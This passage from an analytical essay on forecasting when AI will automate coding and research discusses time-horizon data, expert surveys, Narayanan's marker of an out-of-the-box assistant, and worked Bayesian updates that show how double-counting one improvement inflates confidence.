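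An error in the revenue target has little effect on the forecast date while growth is fast. If revenue grows sixfold a year, which is in the middle of the forecast's range, a threefold error in the target moves the date by about seven months. If growth slows to twofold a year, the same error moves it by 19 months. Growth must slow at some point, because a company earning $70 billion a year would be earning $15 trillion a year after three years of sixfold annual growth.

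Both new methods gave dates close to the one from time horizons, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people guessed the parameters for each method, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The combined model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly to allow for things the model leaves out.

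Three months later, a different kind of evidence changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

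The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. If the estimate is right, it also exceeds the overall speedup in Newman's slow scenario, where researchers work twice as fast but still have to wait for chips.

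However, the attribution to AI is disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the shorter forecasts an improvement but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier and some are now overreacting.

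### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of AI experts, along with *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the experts' median year gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, lower than the date alone suggests.

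The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that an AI company kept for its own research wouldn't count, however capable it was, but a system on sale would count even if hardly anyone bought it.

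Panellists also have to predict their colleagues' opinions, which may differ from their own. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented an earlier question of this kind, as the comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show.

The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. In April and May, the median expert expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but at METR's slower historical rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in less than ten months.

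This is a stronger reason to discount what the panel says about benchmarks than to discount its 2050 forecast. An expert can underestimate how fast models improve at software tasks and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

### Narayanan's marker

Forecasters are easier to hold to account when they say in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra worried that AI companies might build a very general system mostly through simulations and internal use. Narayanan doubted this because he thought much of the learning had to happen in real organisations.

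Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a fairly general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that worked out of the box and could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He answered that this "would definitely be a big shift", because developers would have had to overcome half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions on a web page and an agent follows them. He said that if they managed that within a year or two, even for one application, it would significantly change his assessment.

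Companies sell assistants that are meant to work out of the box. In May, AI to ROI's *News & Analysis* (2026) described Google's Gemini Spark as a serious challenger to other assistants "if it works as demonstrated". In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that purchases made through agents were rising rapidly. But developers may have connected those agents to particular shops one at a time, and Narayanan's marker excludes that kind of preparation. Claude Opus 4.8 also failed to complete most of the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 in June, which is a reason for doubt. Neither sales nor benchmarks settle whether an assistant works out of the box.

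A fair trial would not cost much. Researchers could give a hundred people an assistant that has their usual passwords, ask each person to delegate ten errands, and count how many errands it completed without help and how many wrong purchases it made. The errands should include some where mistakes are expensive. Narayanan pointed out that agents that write research reports became useful before shopping agents did, partly because writing a bad paragraph does much less harm than booking the wrong flight.

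The arrival of such an assistant would change a forecast more than its absence would. Suppose it had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 on a short timeline and a 5% chance on a long one. Its arrival would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the short timeline. Its absence would have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, which would lower a 30% forecast of the short timeline only to about 27%.

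Narayanan would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping agent that was too slow and expensive to sell, since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He said his views would also change substantially if AI companies were letting AI lead teams, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money. Anthropic's automation index comes close to this for research, but people still supervise the work, and the index doesn't cover the company's purchasing.

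AI companies' forecasts seldom come with intermediate markers. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls its imprecision and lack of intermediate steps unfortunate. Redwood therefore tried to work out what Anthropic's critics and supporters should expect to see along the way if the prediction were true.

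### Which observations separate the forecasts

The table compares what the two timelines predict for five kinds of deployment data.

| Observation | On a short timeline | On a long timeline | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Rises quickly | Can also rise quickly | Vendors call older software "agents" |
| Autonomous steps at constant reliability | Rise quickly in many fields | Rise mainly where software can check the work | Smaller steps, easier cases, unrecorded corrections |
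| Engineering for each new workflow | Falls toward a short written request | Stays high in each new field | Reused connections to the same company's systems |
| Success on unfamiliar work | Stays high without preparation | Drops sharply | Similar tasks in the training data, unreported failures |
| Limits after a better model arrives | Loosen within months | Mostly stay in place | Company policy, competition, complacency |

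The step count should matter a lot to someone with a short timeline. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that when the group began writing its scenario, Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things except tasks with many steps. But slow growth in step counts wouldn't rule out a sudden improvement. Cotra suspects that agents are unreliable mainly because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors, and that gaining those abilities may quickly make them dependable.

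The type of task can also change the result more than a new model does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. A company that moved its agents from typical internal work to easily checked code could therefore report runs 40 to 60 times longer without changing the model.

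Naam finds a much larger gap for internal work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes in Google's. The horizons he infers from the models' scores on Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. However, METR never measured those horizons, so some of the gap may come from extrapolating its chart too far.

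The amount of engineering each workflow requires is a better guide to generality. Cotra describes AI companies' hope that millions of practice runs on games and simulations will let a model learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million. Researchers would have to look for a similar drop in engineering work at new customers, because a second agent at the same shop can reuse the first one's access to the order database.

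Success on unfamiliar work would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. The experiment Narayanan would find most convincing is to teach an agent a real-world skill, such as drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. If the agent then did well with real clients, that would be strong evidence against his claim that learning has to happen in real organisations.

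Companies may keep limits on their agents out of caution even after a better model arrives, and forecasters can mistake those limits for the model's own. Suppose 80 of 100 surveyed companies stop their agents after ten steps, and 60 of those would keep the rule however good the model was. If the survey were repeated with a perfect model, a forecaster who read it as a measure of capability would still conclude that most agents couldn't be trusted. To avoid this mistake, researchers should ask each company what error rate would persuade it to change its rule.

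### A worked update

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster gives a short timeline a 30% chance, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. She then learns three things about deployed agents and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each.

| What she learns | Ratio | New odds | Chance of a short timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded agents are widespread | 0.9 | 0.39 | 28% |
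| Companies loosen limits quickly | 2 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Agents succeed in new workflows without new engineering | 3 | 2.31 | 70% |

The last step is correct only if success in new workflows is independent of the loosened limits once we know which timeline is right. It probably isn't, since one better model could cause both.

Suppose companies have a 40% chance of loosening their limits quickly on a short timeline and a 20% chance on a long one, a likelihood ratio of 2. Success in new workflows, considered alone, has a 60% chance on a short timeline and a 20% chance on a long one, a ratio of 3. A forecaster who starts at 28% for the short timeline and multiplies the two ratios would end at 70%. But if companies have already loosened their limits, the models are probably good, so success in new workflows is likely on either timeline, perhaps 90% on the short one and 75% on the long one. The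 second ratio is then only 1.2, and the forecaster should end at 48%.

She can avoid the problem by estimating how likely the two observations are to occur together. With these numbers, the probability is 36% on a short timeline (0.40 × 0.90) and 15% on a long one (0.20 × 0.75), so the combined ratio is 2.4, not 6.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were in the 70% calculation.

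| Assumption | Low value | Final forecast | High value | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 10% | 38% | 50% | 84% |
| Ratio for widespread agents | 0.8 | 67% | 1.1 | 74% |
| Ratio for loosened limits | 1 | 54% | 3 | 78% |
| Ratio for new workflows | 1.2 | 48% | 5 | 79% |

The starting forecast matters more than any ratio, so two people who agree completely about the deployment data could still end up at 38% and 84%. Among the ratios, the one for new workflows matters most, while the number of agents hardly matters. Much of the uncertainty about the ratio for new workflows comes from not knowing the overlap.

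Researchers have documented only the first of the three observations well. Nobody has tracked the same companies' limits across several models, or measured how much engineering each new workflow takes. Given these ratios, what we know about deployed agents in 2026 would lower the forecaster's estimate from 30% to 28%.

Counting one improvement several times is an easy mistake with real data too. A better model tends to raise revenue, coding uplift and time horizons together, so a forecaster who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each could become very confident from a single release.

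### Changing the threshold after the result

Forecasters can also change the capability threshold they use. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one.

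If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, dividing the requirement by three brings the date forward by about six months, even without faster progress. Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast through its measured horizon, which helped persuade him that horizons were doubling faster. Using the model as evidence for both changes counts the same improvement twice, unless its usefulness in practice gave him information that METR's tests didn't.

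Kokotajlo stated the change openly and kept the definition of an automated coder the same, so readers who disagree with his adjustment can undo it. Changing the definition of general capability would be harder to correct for. A forecaster with a long timeline might say in 2025 that a general system must be able to book any flight, and once a system can do that, say it must be able to run a travel agency. One with a short timeline might predict a system that can do any office job and later accept one that writes excellent code.

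Even a careful survey can leave unclear what forecasters are predicting. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's June report sets the standard at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote describes AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. Two panellists who predicted the same year could then disagree about whether they were right.
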